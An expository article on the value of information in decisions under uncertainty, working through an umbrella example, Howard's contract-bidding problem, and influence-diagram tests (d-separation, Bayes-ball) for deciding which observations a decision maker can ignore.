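# Value of information in decisions under uncertainty: which observations to condition on and which to ignore

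## What an observation is worth to a decision

The value of information is how much an observation, made before a choice, improves the result a decision maker can expect from choosing well. The American engineer Ronald Howard gave the concept its standard form in 1966, and economists, statisticians, philosophers and designers of AI systems now use it to decide what is worth finding out. In principle, a person who can observe many things before acting could plan a separate response to every combination of observations, but the number of combinations grows so fast that this soon becomes impractical. Much of the subject is therefore about how to tell which observations a decision maker can ignore, and how much worse the expected result will be without them.

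Suppose someone walking to work has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the walker expects something, and the walker gives rain a probability of 0.4 and dry weather 0.6. A utility measures how much the walker values an outcome. Carrying the umbrella has utility 7 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each kind of weather. It is 7 for carrying the umbrella and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for leaving it at home. Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, so the walker takes the umbrella.

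Now suppose the walker first reads a forecast that is always right. The walker then carries the umbrella only on wet days, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. The best available without the forecast was 7, so the forecast is worth 1.8. All of the gain comes from dry days, when the walker gets 10 instead of the 7 from carrying an umbrella.

Suppose the forecast is right only 80% of the time, in both dry and wet weather. The walker can work out how far to trust it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A dry day with a dry forecast has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a wet day with a dry forecast has probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The forecast is therefore dry on 56% of mornings, and the chance of dry weather is then 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.857. Leaving the umbrella then has expected utility 8.57, more than the 7 from carrying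 it. After a forecast of rain, carrying it is much better. Averaged over both forecasts, the walker's expected utility is 7.88, so this forecast is worth 0.88.

| Forecast accuracy | Report | How often | Chance of dry weather | Leave | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | dry | 0.56 | 0.857 | 8.57 | 7 |
| 80% | rain | 0.44 | 0.273 | 2.73 | 7 |
| 55% | dry | 0.51 | 0.647 | 6.47 | 7 |
| 55% | rain | 0.49 | 0.551 | 5.51 | 7 |

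The 55% forecast is worth 0 because the walker takes the umbrella whichever report comes. The forecast carries some information, since a dry report raises the chance of dry weather from 0.6 to 0.647. But leaving the umbrella is the better action only when that chance exceeds 0.7, and neither report raises it that far.

Each row of the table is an information state, meaning one combination of the values the decision maker has observed before choosing. A policy assigns an action to every information state. With one two-valued forecast there are four policies: always carry, always leave, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. Case analysis means working out the best action separately for each information state, as the table does.

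If we repeat the calculation for other accuracies, the forecast is worth nothing until it is right about 61% of the time, and then its value rises linearly to 1.8. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives a general result about such flat stretches. In any non-trivial problem, the first small amount of information has positive value if the signals suit the decision as well as possible, but almost always has no value if they suit it as badly as possible.

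For the general formula, write X for the observation, x for a value it can take, a for an action, and E[u(a) | x] for the expected utility of a once the decision maker has seen x. Then:

value of X = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[u(a) | x] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

The decision maker chooses the best action for each x in the first term, but must use one action for all x in the second. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the same quantity by comparing two versions of a decision problem that differ only in whether the decision maker sees X. The value of seeing X depends on what else the decision maker sees, which is the same in both versions.

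The umbrella problem in artint.info's *Sequential Decisions* illustrates that dependence. Rain has probability 0.3, the forecast can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and utilities range from 0 to 100. With no observation, the best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, which has an expected utility of 70. The best policy has an expected utility of 77 with the forecast and 91 with the weather itself. By the method in artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control*, seeing the weather is worth 91 − 77 = 14 to someone who already has the forecast, but it is worth 91 − 70 = 21 to someone who doesn't.

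### Why free information cannot hurt

None of the values so far is negative, and for an ideal agent none can be. Let a* be the best action without the observation. Suppose the decision maker looks at X and then does a* anyway. By the rules of probability, averaging E[u(a*) | x] over the possible values of X gives back exactly E[u(a*)], so looking and then ignoring costs nothing. A decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule can do at least as well as that in every information state, by choosing whatever is best given x. Hence

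Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[u(a) | x] ≥ Σₓ P(x) · E[u(a*) | x] = E[u(a*)].

If a* is still optimal for every x that can occur, the two sides are equal and the observation adds nothing. Otherwise, the gain is strictly positive. *Revelation Control* (Wang, 2026) states that extra information has zero value if and only if some policy that ignores it is still optimal for an agent who has it.

For a choice between two actions, Wang also proves a formula that is quicker to use than the table. The value of the observation is the smaller of two totals. The first total adds up, over the information states in which leaving the umbrella is better, the margin times the probability of the state. The second does the same for the states in which carrying it is better. With the perfect forecast, leaving is better by 3 on 60% of days, which gives 1.8, and carrying is better by 7 on 40%, which gives 2.8, so the value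 is 1.8. With the 80% forecast, the totals are 0.88 and 1.88, so the value is 0.88. With the 55% forecast, leaving is never better, so its total and the value are both 0.

The theorem is older than the statistician I. J. Good's three-page 1967 note, which philosophers usually credit for it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a 1931 paper in which the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made closely related arguments. One of her examples was a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had a version in unpublished notes from the 1920s.

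The guarantee applies to expected value, so the forecast can still do harm on a particular morning. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, warns against thinking the theorem obvious on the ground that true evidence must always help. On 8% of days in the umbrella case, the 80% forecast is dry but the day turns out wet, and the walker gets 0 instead of the 7 guaranteed without the forecast. On 48% of days, a correct dry forecast brings 10 instead of 7. The gain is 0.48 × 3 = 1.44 and the loss is 0.08 × 7 = 0.56, which leaves the 0.88 found earlier.

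Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change the weather or the options, and the decision maker must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. The proof also assumes the decision maker can ignore the result, the condition that *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) singles out for agents who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Where conditions like these fail, an agent can have reason to turn down free information.

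### How the cases multiply

Even if information never hurts, using all of it is difficult because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of observations. A set of n yes-or-no observations gives 2ⁿ information states, which is 1,024 for ten observations, more than a million for twenty, and more than a billion for thirty. Each state needs its own probabilities and its own search for the best action. The number of possible policies grows even faster. A yes-or-no decision with n yes-or-no observations has 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5 (artint.info). Nobody has to list those rules, because the best action in each information state can be found separately, but that still takes 2ⁿ searches.

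A decision maker who estimates the probabilities from past cases has to divide those cases among the states. Twenty yes-or-no observations define 1,048,576 possible states, so a million records average less than one per state.

Dropping a single yes-or-no observation halves all of this. The theorem leaves out the effort of calculation, so it doesn't reflect this saving, and justifying pruning requires showing that the loss is zero or small.

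### Grounds for leaving an observation out

The reasons for dropping an observation differ mostly in how much a decision maker has to know to be sure of them.

Some observations carry no information about the payoff once the others are known. A walker who has read the forecast learns nothing more from a neighbour who only repeats it. A diagram of what depends on what is often enough to establish this without numbers, and van Merwijk and colleagues call an observation "nonrequisite" when the diagram alone rules it out. Only the part of the payoff that the decision can influence matters. News about the walker's pension may predict how good the year will be, but it doesn't help the walker decide whether to take an umbrella.

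An observation that is worthless on its own can be valuable once the others are in, so it is not safe to drop just because it looks irrelevant alone. Suppose a friend who knows the weather sends either the true forecast or its opposite, depending on a fair coin toss. The walker learns nothing about rain from the message alone or the coin alone, but together they give a perfect forecast, worth the full 1.8. van Merwijk and colleagues use codes of this kind in their proof that, for a broad class of diagrams, any observation their diagram test retains is valuable under some choice of numbers.

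Other observations matter only in some circumstances. In an example from the same textbook, an agent may hear a report of people leaving a building and may check for smoke, at a cost of 20, before deciding whether to call the fire department. Seeing no smoke is evidence against a fire only if the agent checked. The three yes-or-no observations (report, checked, smoke seen) give eight information states for the call, but only six can occur, because an agent that has not checked never sees smoke. The plan therefore needs the smoke observation only in the branch where the agent checked.

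Some observations, like the 55% forecast, are informative but never change the choice. Whether this is true of an observation depends on the utilities as well as the probabilities, and a change in either can make the observation matter. If the walker minded getting wet less, for example, the same forecast could change the choice. The same reasoning applies to the possible results of a single observation. In the textbook's umbrella problem, the best action is to leave the umbrella at home after either a sunny or a cloudy forecast, so the walker can treat the two as one case without losing any expected utility.

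This ground can fail when several observations arrive together. Suppose the walker has three independent forecasts, each right 55% of the time. Each is worth 0 alone, and any two are worth 0 together. But if all three predict dry weather, the chance of it rises to about 0.73, above the 0.7 at which leaving becomes the better choice, and the set of three is worth about 0.04. A walker who tested the forecasts one at a time and discarded each would miss this small gain.

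Finally, an observation can cost more than it is worth. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, define the net value of information as its value minus the cost of acquiring it. *The Value of Information and Control*, from an earlier edition of the textbook on artint.info, gives an example from the fire problem. Installing a relay would let the agent hear the alarm directly instead of relying on reports of people leaving. This would raise the expected utility of the best policy from −22.6 to −6.3, a gain of 16.3. If the relay costs 20, the agent should not install it.

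Subtracting cost from value requires both to be in the same units, which needs care when the cost is money. Poh and Horvitz define the value of perfect information as the highest price the decision maker would pay for it, and show that this generally equals the difference in expected utility only if the decision maker is risk-neutral. If the umbrella payoffs were in pounds and the walker's utility were the square root of the money, the perfect forecast would be worth about £1.72, compared with £1.80 for a risk-neutral walker.

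Even when information costs no money, reasoning and searching a large memory take time. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, consider a robot that replaces a control board inside an appliance and hundreds of steps later has to put each cable back in the right socket, relying on one camera frame among thousands. They propose that the robot should recall the set of stored frames with the greatest value for the current decision, after subtracting a fixed penalty for each frame recalled. Estimating these values is hard, and they had not yet implemented their estimator. Their pilot system instead learned what to recall by trial and error.

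## Bidding for a contract: pricing two unknowns separately and together

Howard introduced the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) with a problem small enough to solve by hand. A firm is competing for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. It knows neither what the work will cost nor its rivals' lowest bid. Howard asked how much the firm should pay to learn either number, or both.

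Let the firm's cost be c, the lowest rival bid r and the firm's own bid b, all in millions of dollars. Howard assumed that c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and r anywhere between 0 and 2. He also assumed that c and r are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and that the firm's bid affects neither. If b is below r, the firm wins and makes b − c. Otherwise it makes nothing. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its expected profit.

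### Four calculations

With no information, the firm's chance of winning with a bid of b is 1 − b/2, and its average cost is 1/2. Because c and r are independent, the firm can multiply its chance of winning by its average margin:

expected profit = (1 − b/2)(b − 1/2)

A higher bid raises the margin but lowers the chance of winning. The slope of expected profit with respect to the bid b is 5/4 − b, so the best bid is 5/4. The firm then wins with probability 3/8 at an average margin of 3/4, for an expected profit of 9/32, or 27/96.

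If the firm knows its cost c, then c replaces the average cost of 1/2 in the formula. The best bid becomes 1 + c/2 and the expected profit ½(1 − c/2)². Averaged over all values of c, this profit is 7/24, or 28/96, compared with 27/96 when the firm doesn't know its cost. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 1/96 of a million dollars, about $10,400.

A firm that knows the rival bid r can win by bidding just under it, for an expected profit of r − 1/2. It should do this if r is above 1/2 and stay out otherwise. Its expected profit before learning r is therefore ½∫(r − ½)dr from r = 1/2 to r = 2, which is 9/16, or 54/96. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, or $281,250, and doubles the firm's expected profit.

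If the firm knows both r and c, it bids just under r whenever r exceeds c. Its expected profit for a given cost is (2 − c)²/4, which averages 7/12, or 56/96. This is 29/96 more than it expects when it knows neither number. The values of learning each number alone add up to only 28/96.

| The firm knows | Best bid | Chance of winning | Chance of a loss | Expected profit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
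| neither | 5/4 | 3/8 | 0 | 27/96 | – |
| its cost | 1 + c/2 | 3/8 | 0 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| the rival bid | just under r, if r > 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| both | just under r, if r > c | 3/4 | 0 | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The expected profits and values match those in Howard's paper. Howard also wrote there that a firm with only one of the two numbers could lose money, but this is true only if that number is the rival bid. His 1967 sequel, in the same Howard and Matheson volume, has the correct result. A firm that knows its cost always bids above it, whereas a firm that knows only r loses money when r is between 1/2 and 1 and the cost is higher than r.

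### Why the rival bid is worth 27 times as much

The firm's range of possible values for the rival bid r is only twice as wide as its range for the cost c. Howard explained the gap in value by noting that knowing r, unlike knowing c, lets the firm decide whether it gets the contract.

The gain from knowing r has two equal parts. When r is between 1/2 and 5/4, knowing r lets the firm win a contract it would otherwise lose, which adds 9/64 to its expected profit. When r is above 5/4, the firm would win anyway, but knowing r lets it charge more, which adds another 9/64.

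Knowing the cost c changes the bid only a little. The best bid is 1 + c/2, and the uninformed bid of 5/4 is always within 1/4 of it. A bid that differs from the best one by d reduces the expected profit by d²/2, so not knowing the cost reduces it by at most 1/32, and by 1/96 on average.

Measures of uncertainty leave all of this out. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is four times as large for r as for c. Entropy, the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is one bit higher for r than for c, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Neither comparison gives a ratio of 27. Howard objected to using Shannon's measure for decisions because it depends on probabilities alone. By that measure, news that a person has lost everything on the stock market carries the same amount of information as news that they will have whale steak for supper,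 if the two events are equally likely.

After a small change to the problem, the more uncertain unknown becomes the less valuable one to learn. Suppose the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3/2, while the cost still ranges from 0 to 1. The rival bid now has a quarter of the variance of the cost, and one bit less entropy. With no information, the firm's best bid is just under 1, which always wins and brings an expected profit of 1/2. If it knew r, it could charge 1/4 more on average. Knowing c is worth only 1/48, and helps only when the cost is above 1/2, when the firm does better to raise its bid and risk losing the contract. A firm that investigated whatever it was most unsure of would start with the cost, although learning the rival bid is worth 12 times as much. Greater uncertainty about a single unknown doesn't always make information about it more valuable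 either. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits this result to a 1974 paper by Gould.

The size of these values depends on c and r being independent, which is often doubtful in real auctions. Another paper in the Howard and Matheson volume, by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, deals with oil leases, where every company estimates the value of the same oil. The winner tends to be the company that overestimated it most. In their worked example, each company bids half its own estimate, and the bidders' overall return falls from about 17% with one bidder to about 8% with eight. Similarly, if the price of steel drives every contractor's costs, the firm that wins has probably underestimated them. A contractor in this position can't calculate its expected profit by multiplying its chance of winning by its average margin,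 because its expected cost is higher when it wins. A rival's bid would then also be evidence about the firm's own cost.

### Why the values do not add up

Even when two unknowns are independent, the value of learning both need not equal the sum of the values of learning each alone, because the firm uses both numbers in the same decision. Independence means only that one number is no evidence about the other.

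If the firm doesn't know r, learning c moves its bid by at most 1/4. If it knows r, it only has to decide whether to do the work at a price just under r, and that decision can depend on c. When r is above 1, the contract is profitable at any cost. When r is between 1/2 and 1, knowing c lets the firm avoid contracts that would lose money, and when r is below 1/2, it lets the firm take low-cost jobs it would otherwise have refused. Knowing c changes the decision with probability 1/8 and raises profit by 1/6 on average when it does, so it is worth 1/48, or 2/96, twice its value when the firm knows nothing else.

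The values do add up if the firm measures the value of each number given what it already knows. Learning c and then r is worth 1/96 + 28/96 = 29/96, and learning r and then c is worth 27/96 + 2/96 = 29/96.

Suppose a firm can pay $15,000 for a study that would reveal the cost exactly. On its own the study is worth about $10,400, so the firm would turn it down. If the firm already knew the rival bid, the study would be worth about $20,800, and the firm should buy it. In the extreme case, an observation is worthless alone but valuable when combined with another, like the coded message and the coin toss in the umbrella example.

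Knowing both c and r can also be worth less than the sum of their separate values. In the changed problem, where r is always at least 1, a firm that knows r should bid just under it whatever the cost. Learning c as well adds nothing, although knowing c alone is worth 1/48. The pair is therefore worth 12/48, while the separate values sum to 13/48. Bickel cites a 1989 proof by Samson and colleagues that the joint value of independent observations can be larger than, smaller than or equal to the sum of their separate values.

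A decision maker who wants to discard observations therefore has to value each one given the others being kept, and revalue the rest after every removal. In the changed problem, the firm can safely ignore its cost as long as it knows the rival bid. If it later loses access to the rival bid, it no longer has that reason to ignore its cost.

### The clairvoyant as a ceiling

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could tell the firm its exact cost before it bids. No real source would do this, but he treated the value of the clairvoyant's answer as the most that any study of the same unknown could be worth. He compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. In his problem, the answer about cost is worth 1/96, so the firm shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge considerably less than that.

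The limit holds because a firm that knew the exact cost could add the right kind of random errors to produce an imperfect report, then act on that report alone. So it can do at least as well as a firm that has only the report. The argument requires that the report give information about profit only through what it reveals about the cost. A report from an accountant who had also heard gossip about the rivals could be worth more than 1/96. The limit for a consultant who studies both unknowns is 29/96, which is more than the sum of the two separate limits.

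Real sources can be worth far less than exact information, and the shortfall varies widely. Suppose an accountant can say only whether the cost is above or below 1/2. The firm then adjusts its bid to an expected cost of 3/4 or 1/4. This report is worth 1/128, three quarters of the value of knowing the cost exactly. An informant who can say only whether the rival bid is above or below 1 provides information worth 1/32, a ninth of the value of knowing that bid exactly. Each source gives one of two equally likely answers and so removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, but the informant's answer is worth four times as much as the accountant's.

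The ceiling can therefore rule a study out, but it can't justify buying one. Bickel gives the example of an oil company that expects a well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can buy a seismic survey for $2 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company, and Bickel notes that some practitioners would take this as enough reason to buy the survey. Others would reason that because the survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value, the survey must be worth half as much as perfect information. Bickel's formula for imperfect information values the survey at about $0.83 million, less than half its price.

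Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, gives a ceiling on the value of a particular study that is tighter than the value of perfect information. Some results would leave the decision maker with beliefs that lie between those that other results would produce. Ponssard's method drops these intermediate results and reassigns their probability to the more extreme ones in whatever way gives the highest value. In a textbook example where perfect information is worth 70 and the study 25.25, his ceiling is about 36.

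### When the value is also a price

Howard treated the gain in expected profit as the most the firm should pay. That is right for a risk-neutral firm but not, as the umbrella example showed, for every decision maker. The highest price any firm would pay is the sum k that leaves it indifferent:

best E[u(profit with the information − k)] = best E[u(profit without it)]

Here u is the firm's utility for money. For a risk-neutral firm u is linear, so k can be taken outside the expectation.

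A risk-averse firm values an extra dollar less the richer it is. Paying for information makes it poorer, which can change the bid it prefers, so in general it has to solve the equation for k. The exception is the exponential utility u(x) = −e^(−x/R), where R is the risk tolerance. A firm with this utility is roughly indifferent to an even chance of gaining R or losing R/2. Subtracting k from every payoff multiplies every utility by the same factor, so the ranking of bids doesn't change. As Bickel states, the price then equals the difference between two certain equivalents, the sure sums the firm would accept in place of gambles. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, also converts utilities to dollars and subtracts, and notes that for utilities in general the result only approximates the value of information.

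If Howard's firm has a risk tolerance of $1 million, then without information it bids about $1.15 million instead of $1.25 million, and it would pay about $209,000 instead of $281,250 to learn the rival bid. Much of the value of knowing that bid comes from the chance to take on more work at an uncertain cost, which is less attractive to a cautious firm.

Risk aversion has the opposite effect in the oil company's case. Bickel calculates that with a risk tolerance of $100 million, the company would pay $4.90 million for perfect information about the well, compared with $3.96 million if it were risk-neutral. Without information the company would drill and accept a 31% chance of losing money, and a cautious company gains more from avoiding that risk. By the same formulas, the survey's value rises from $0.83 million to about $1.26 million, which is still less than its price.

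Mehrez (1985), in *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, showed that if a project's expected profit is zero or negative, a risk-neutral decision maker will pay at least as much for perfect information about it as a risk-averse one. Neither would take on the project without the information, so the information doesn't spare them a possible loss. It only gives them a chance of a gain, which is worth less to the risk-averse decision maker.

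## Predicting a student's grade: reading off a diagram which observations can be ignored

Howard's firm needed probabilities for its cost and for the rival bid to work out what knowing either number was worth. A decision maker can sometimes rule out an observation without any probabilities, by drawing a diagram of which variables depend on which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of a university that uses a model to predict new students' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, the school affects the quality of a student's education, which affects the grade, while gender affects neither. The diagram alone shows that the model can ignore gender without predicting any worse, but it doesn't show this for the high school.

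### How to read an influence diagram

The university's diagram is an influence diagram, a form that Poh and Horvitz trace to work by Howard and colleagues in the late 1970s. It contains three kinds of variable. Chance variables are outside the decision maker's control, decisions are what the decision maker chooses, and utilities measure how good the result is. If there are several utilities, the decision maker tries to maximise the expected value of their sum. Here the decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction. The arrows are:

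- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

An arrow into a decision means the decision maker sees that variable before choosing. Any other arrow means the probabilities of the variable it points to can depend on the variable it comes from. The arrows may not form a loop.

Each missing arrow in the diagram is an assumption. The conclusion about gender depends on there being no arrow from gender to the school, the education or the grade. If gender did affect grades, the diagram would need another arrow and the conclusion would change. Adding an unnecessary arrow does less harm than leaving out a needed one, because it can only make the decision maker keep an observation that was safe to ignore.

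### Chains, forks and colliders

Knowing one variable often helps to predict another. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed d-separation, a rule for telling from the diagram when it cannot help. Applying the rule means checking every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows when tracing the paths. A path is open if information can flow along it and closed otherwise. Whether a path is open depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it and on which variables the decision maker already knows.

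In a chain such as high school → education → grade, the arrows run in one direction. The school helps predict the grade until the quality of the education is known. Knowing this middle variable closes the path, so the school then adds no information about the grade.

In a fork, such as education ← high school → predicted grade, two variables depend on a third. A high predicted grade is evidence that the student had a good education, because both depend on the school. But the prediction adds nothing about the education for someone who already knows the school, so knowing the middle variable again closes the path.

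In a collider, two arrows meet head to head. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of Pearl's in which either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. The two causes are independent, so news of an earthquake is normally no evidence about burglars. But if the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The situation is similar after a call from the security company, because the call is evidence that the alarm went off. A collider is therefore closed until the decision maker knows the middle variable or something that variable affects.

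A path is open only if it is open at every variable along it. If every path between two variables is closed, the known variables d-separate them, and the two variables are independent given the known ones, whatever probabilities the diagram contains.

### The test for one decision

Let D be a decision and X a variable that the decision maker sees before it. X is nonrequisite for D if D and the other observations d-separate X from every utility that D can affect:

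X ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ (O_D without X)

Here ⊥ means "is d-separated from", the bar means "given", U_D is the set of utilities that D can affect, and O_D is everything the decision maker sees before D. If the condition fails, X is requisite. The test treats D as known because the decision maker compares actions one at a time and needs to know whether X would change the expected utility of a given action.

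Two paths lead from gender to accuracy. The first, gender → predicted grade → accuracy, is closed because the predicted grade is known. The second is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path there, but the path is still closed by the fork at the high school, which is also known. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. The high school is requisite because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy has no known variable between its ends and is therefore open.

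Ignoring gender doesn't make the predictions any less accurate. For a given school and a given prediction, the probability that the prediction is accurate is the same for men and women, so the best prediction for a woman from some school is just as good for a man from that school. Even if the best policy used gender, a policy that treated every student as a woman would do as well. If there are 500 high schools, ignoring gender reduces the number of information states from 1,000 to 500.

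Everitt and colleagues extend the argument to all the nonrequisite observations of a single decision, so the decision maker can drop them together. This doesn't always work for observations that are merely worthless one at a time, such as the walker's three weak forecasts.

The same test works for a variable that the model doesn't see yet, if the modeller first adds an arrow from it to the decision. The results depend on what else the model sees:

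| The model sees | Requisite | Nonrequisite |
|---|---|---|
| gender, high school | high school | gender |
| gender, high school, race | high school | gender, race |
| gender, race | race | gender |
| gender, high school, education | education | gender, high school |

A model that sees a student's high school gains nothing by also seeing their race, but it can still treat students differently by race, because race affects which school they attend. Everitt and colleagues suggest preventing this by hiding the school from the model. However, the model would then have a use for race if it ever gained access to a student's race.

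### Bayes-ball

Checking every path by hand soon becomes impractical, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram. Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, a paper that dates from 1998, gives a method that avoids listing them. Imagine a ball that starts at the utilities the decision can affect and travels along the arrows in either direction, ignoring the arrows into decisions. In what follows, a variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are those it has arrows to. The ball moves as follows:

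- At an unknown variable, a ball from a child goes on to all the parents and all the children. A ball from a parent goes on to all the children.
- At a known variable, a ball from a child stops. A ball from a parent bounces back to all the parents.

These rules reproduce the behaviour of chains, forks and colliders. Shachter adds a rule that when an unknown variable is an exact function of its parents, a ball arriving from a child goes on only to the parents. The requisite observations are the known variables that the ball reaches.

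In the university's diagram, the ball starts at accuracy and goes to the grade and the predicted grade. It stops at the predicted grade, which counts as known. From the grade it goes to education and then to high school, where it stops. It never reaches gender, which confirms the earlier result. It never reaches race either, so the university can ignore race when it builds the model. The university needs only the probabilities of education given high school, of the grade given education, and of accuracy given the grade and the predicted grade.

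The method marks each variable when the ball leaves it, so the ball crosses each arrow at most once in each direction. The running time therefore grows linearly with the number of variables and arrows. This also holds for problems with several decisions, where the fastest earlier method took that time multiplied by the number of decisions.

### Why removal has to be repeated

When a problem has several decisions, dropping an observation from one can make an observation for another useless. In an example from Shachter, a decision maker sees some history, which is evidence about an unknown state of the world, then designs an experiment, sees its result, and takes an action. The result depends on the design and the state, the benefit depends on the action and the state, and the design has a cost. The history, the design and the result are all requisite for the action, and the history is requisite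 for the design.

Now suppose the decision maker will also learn the state before acting. Given the state, nothing else the decision maker has seen is evidence about the benefit, so the test removes the arrows to the action from the history, the design and the result. Without those arrows, the design can affect only the cost, and the history is not evidence about the cost. Testing again therefore shows that the history is nonrequisite for the design too, and the decision maker should choose the design with the lowest cost. The second test is needed because the history appears requisite for the design in the original diagram, where the design can affect the benefit through the action and the history is evidence about the benefit.

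The procedure is therefore to remove one nonrequisite arrow, test the new diagram, and repeat until every remaining observation is requisite. Nilsson and Lauritzen's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2000) states that every diagram has only one minimal version, so the order of removal doesn't matter.

Bayes-ball keeps the history in this example because it works backwards from the last decision and keeps anything that helps to predict what that decision needs, here the state. Shachter pointed out that the history isn't needed to choose the design if cost and benefit are simply added together, although it is needed to calculate how good the whole plan is. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper recommends removing useless observations repeatedly, because Bayes-ball can fail to identify some of them.

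### From a sound test to a complete one

The test is sound, meaning it never discards an observation that could be valuable. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon showed this in 1998 for problems with several decisions and one utility. Nilsson and Lauritzen's 2000 procedure also allows several utilities.

A sound test may still be too cautious, keeping observations that a better test could rule out from the same diagram. A test is complete if it never does this, meaning that for every observation it keeps, some probabilities and utilities consistent with the diagram make that observation valuable.

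Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove completeness in 1999. According to Everitt and colleagues, they assumed that an observation must be valuable if it is evidence about a utility. The news about the walker's pension showed that this doesn't follow. Read literally, their test also counted the observation itself as known, so it would have discarded the observation of the student's high school. Everitt and colleagues gave a correct proof for problems with one decision, and two other groups published independent proofs in 2020.

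These proofs construct numbers that make the observation valuable. In the simplest case, X is a fair coin toss, and the decision maker earns 1 for naming the side it landed on and 0 otherwise. A decision maker who sees the coin always earns 1, and one who doesn't can expect 0.5, so van Merwijk and colleagues put the value of the observation at 0.5. Observing the high school would be worth the same if there were two equally common schools, one where every student got an A and one where every student got a B.

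The construction is harder when the only open path runs through a collider. Suppose A and B are hidden fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, and the decision maker earns 1 for naming B. X is a copy of A, and a second observation, C, is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Knowing C opens the path X ← A → C ← B → payoff. Neither X nor C alone helps in guessing B, but together they reveal it. For someone who sees C, also seeing X raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so X is worth 0.5. This is the friend's code from the umbrella example, with X as the message and C as the coin toss.

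When a path has more colliders, the proofs add more hidden coins, and the decision maker sees whether each neighbouring pair matches. Combining all of these reports with X reveals the last coin, but they are useless without X. Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea by multiplying numbers that are each −1 or 1.

A second decision can make the construction fail. Suppose an agent sees the coin X before both an early and a late decision, and earns 1 if the late decision matches X. The late decision can match X whatever the early one was, so seeing X early is worth nothing. Van Merwijk and colleagues fix this by making the late task depend on the early decision. They add two hidden random bits, numbered 0 and 1. In the early decision, the agent picks one of the numbers. Before the late decision, it sees that number and its bit. It then names a number and guesses that number's bit. It earns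 1 if the guess is right and another 1 if the number it named equals X.

If the agent sees X before the early decision, it can pick the number equal to X, and the total is always 2. Otherwise it picks the wrong number half the time. After a wrong pick, its best late decision is to name X anyway and guess the bit, for an expected total of 1.5. The average without seeing X early is therefore 1.75, so seeing X early is worth 0.25. With more decisions, the proof gives each one a task of this kind. The resulting theorem, from 2022, is that in diagrams called soluble, a chance variable can be valuable for a decision if and only if its arrow to that decision survives repeated removal.

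### What the test does not settle

Completeness guarantees only that an observation the test keeps is valuable for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. If every high school in the university's diagram gave the same mix of good and bad education, knowing a student's school would not help predict the grade, but the test would still keep that observation.

Observations that the test keeps but that have no value may not be rare. In the umbrella problem, the forecast was informative but worthless over a whole range of accuracies, not just at a few special ones. This counts against a suggestion in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper. The paper cites Christopher Meek's result that when a diagram allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities, and suggests that the result could probably be adapted to the value of observations. The test is therefore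 good evidence that an observation is useless when it removes one, but only weak evidence of usefulness when it keeps one.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and is paid if the choices match. The test keeps the first choice as an observation for the second. But the agent can plan in advance to go left both times, so remembering the first choice doesn't help.

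### Agents that forget

A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. The modeller can also check this by d-separation, after adding a variable to each decision to represent its rule. For each decision, the decision and its observations must d-separate the earlier rules from the utilities that decision can affect. A diagram always meets this condition if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done.

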